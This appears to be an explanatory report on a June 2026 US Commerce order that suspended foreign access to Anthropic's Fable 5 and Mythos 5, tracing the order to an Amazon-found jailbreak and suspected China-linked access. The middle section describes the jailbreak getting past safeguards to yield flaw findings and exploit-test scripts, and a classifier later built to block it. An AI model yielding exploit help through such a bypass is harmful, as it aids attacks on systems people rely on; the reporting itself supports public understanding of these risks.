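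Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Wiles and Trump took part in meetings at the White House on Friday 12 June.

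The letter from Commerce reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it required the company to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

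The government has not published the letter. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as requiring US approval before foreign nationals used the models. It reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, stretched laws on the transfer of technology to cover the mere use of an AI system. Discussing the letter on ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire said it was odd that the administration was imposing new controls on models while declining to enforce the Biden-era ones.

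#### The jailbreak

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could also find.

Anthropic later published tests to support its position. Several weaker models identified the same flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had obtained test scripts that someone could turn into working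 demonstrations of an attack. Such scripts are far less than the complete exploits that had made Mythos Preview famous.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models of similar strength. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Ball, who could not tell whether the order targeted Anthropic in particular or came from extreme concern about security.

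#### Suspected Chinese access

Semafor reported a third explanation on 13 June. One person familiar with the matter said the government had imposed the restrictions "partly over suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed" Mythos 5. *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026) noted that the Chinese government could use such access to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic said the government had not raised China with it. The company's accounts of 12 and 30 June discuss the jailbreak in detail but do not mention Chinese access to either model.

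Both statements could be true, since officials might have had a suspicion they did not share with the company. Semafor's account would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards for a jailbreak to get round and went only to selected partners. But the two models are the same underneath, so Commerce may simply have named both. The suspicion also rests on a single unnamed person, and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days.

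The following month, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, gave a broader reason for the brief limits on foreign access, saying they were meant to keep infrastructure safe (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). This is compatible with both explanations, since an attacker could threaten a power grid with a jailbroken Fable 5 or with a stolen login for Mythos 5.

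The order's terms may reflect the law that was available more than the danger officials had in mind, which makes their motive harder to infer. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign spy could, so banning only foreigners was an odd remedy if the jailbreak was the problem. But Commerce could use export law within hours, and that law applies to foreigners.

#### How the order ended

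The government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), removed the licence requirement for named American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. A French engineer at one of these organisations, for example, could use the model again.

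The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 came back online the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes this in its headline as a "fragile truce".

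Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the whole sequence as volatile and ad hoc. It also reported that OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models in late June at the government's request. A developer may therefore restrict access because officials ask it to, without an order. If officials had made such a request about Chinese users in April, outsiders might never have heard of it.

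### Why the June order is not evidence about April

The June order cutting off foreigners does not show that the government was behind the refusal to a foreigner in April. The reported triggers for the order were Amazon's report of a jailbreak of the released Fable 5 and a Chinese group's misuse of a partner's access to Mythos 5. Neither could have happened by April, because Anthropic did not release either model until 9 June. The government's stated policy also changed repeatedly between April and June.

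Unlike Anthropic's regional policy, the order barred Canadians and Britons along with Chinese users. It named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. On these terms, the order did not apply to Mythos Preview, the model the think tank had wanted.

The order shows that Washington was prepared to use its powers over foreign access to Anthropic's models. It also suggests that officials had been uneasy about such access for some time, but the White House's objections in late April already show that unease and are much closer in time to the meeting in Singapore.

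When Anthropic received a direct order in June, it announced the order the same day, described its terms and argued publicly against it. No comparable announcement followed the Singapore meeting, which is slight evidence against a secret order in April. The evidence is weak because in June Anthropic had to explain to customers why two models had vanished, whereas an instruction to keep refusing China would have disrupted nobody, and the company might have been happy to follow it quietly.

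After Commerce lifted the order's controls, no known export rule stopped Anthropic from offering Fable 5 to users in China, and only the company's own rules prevented it.
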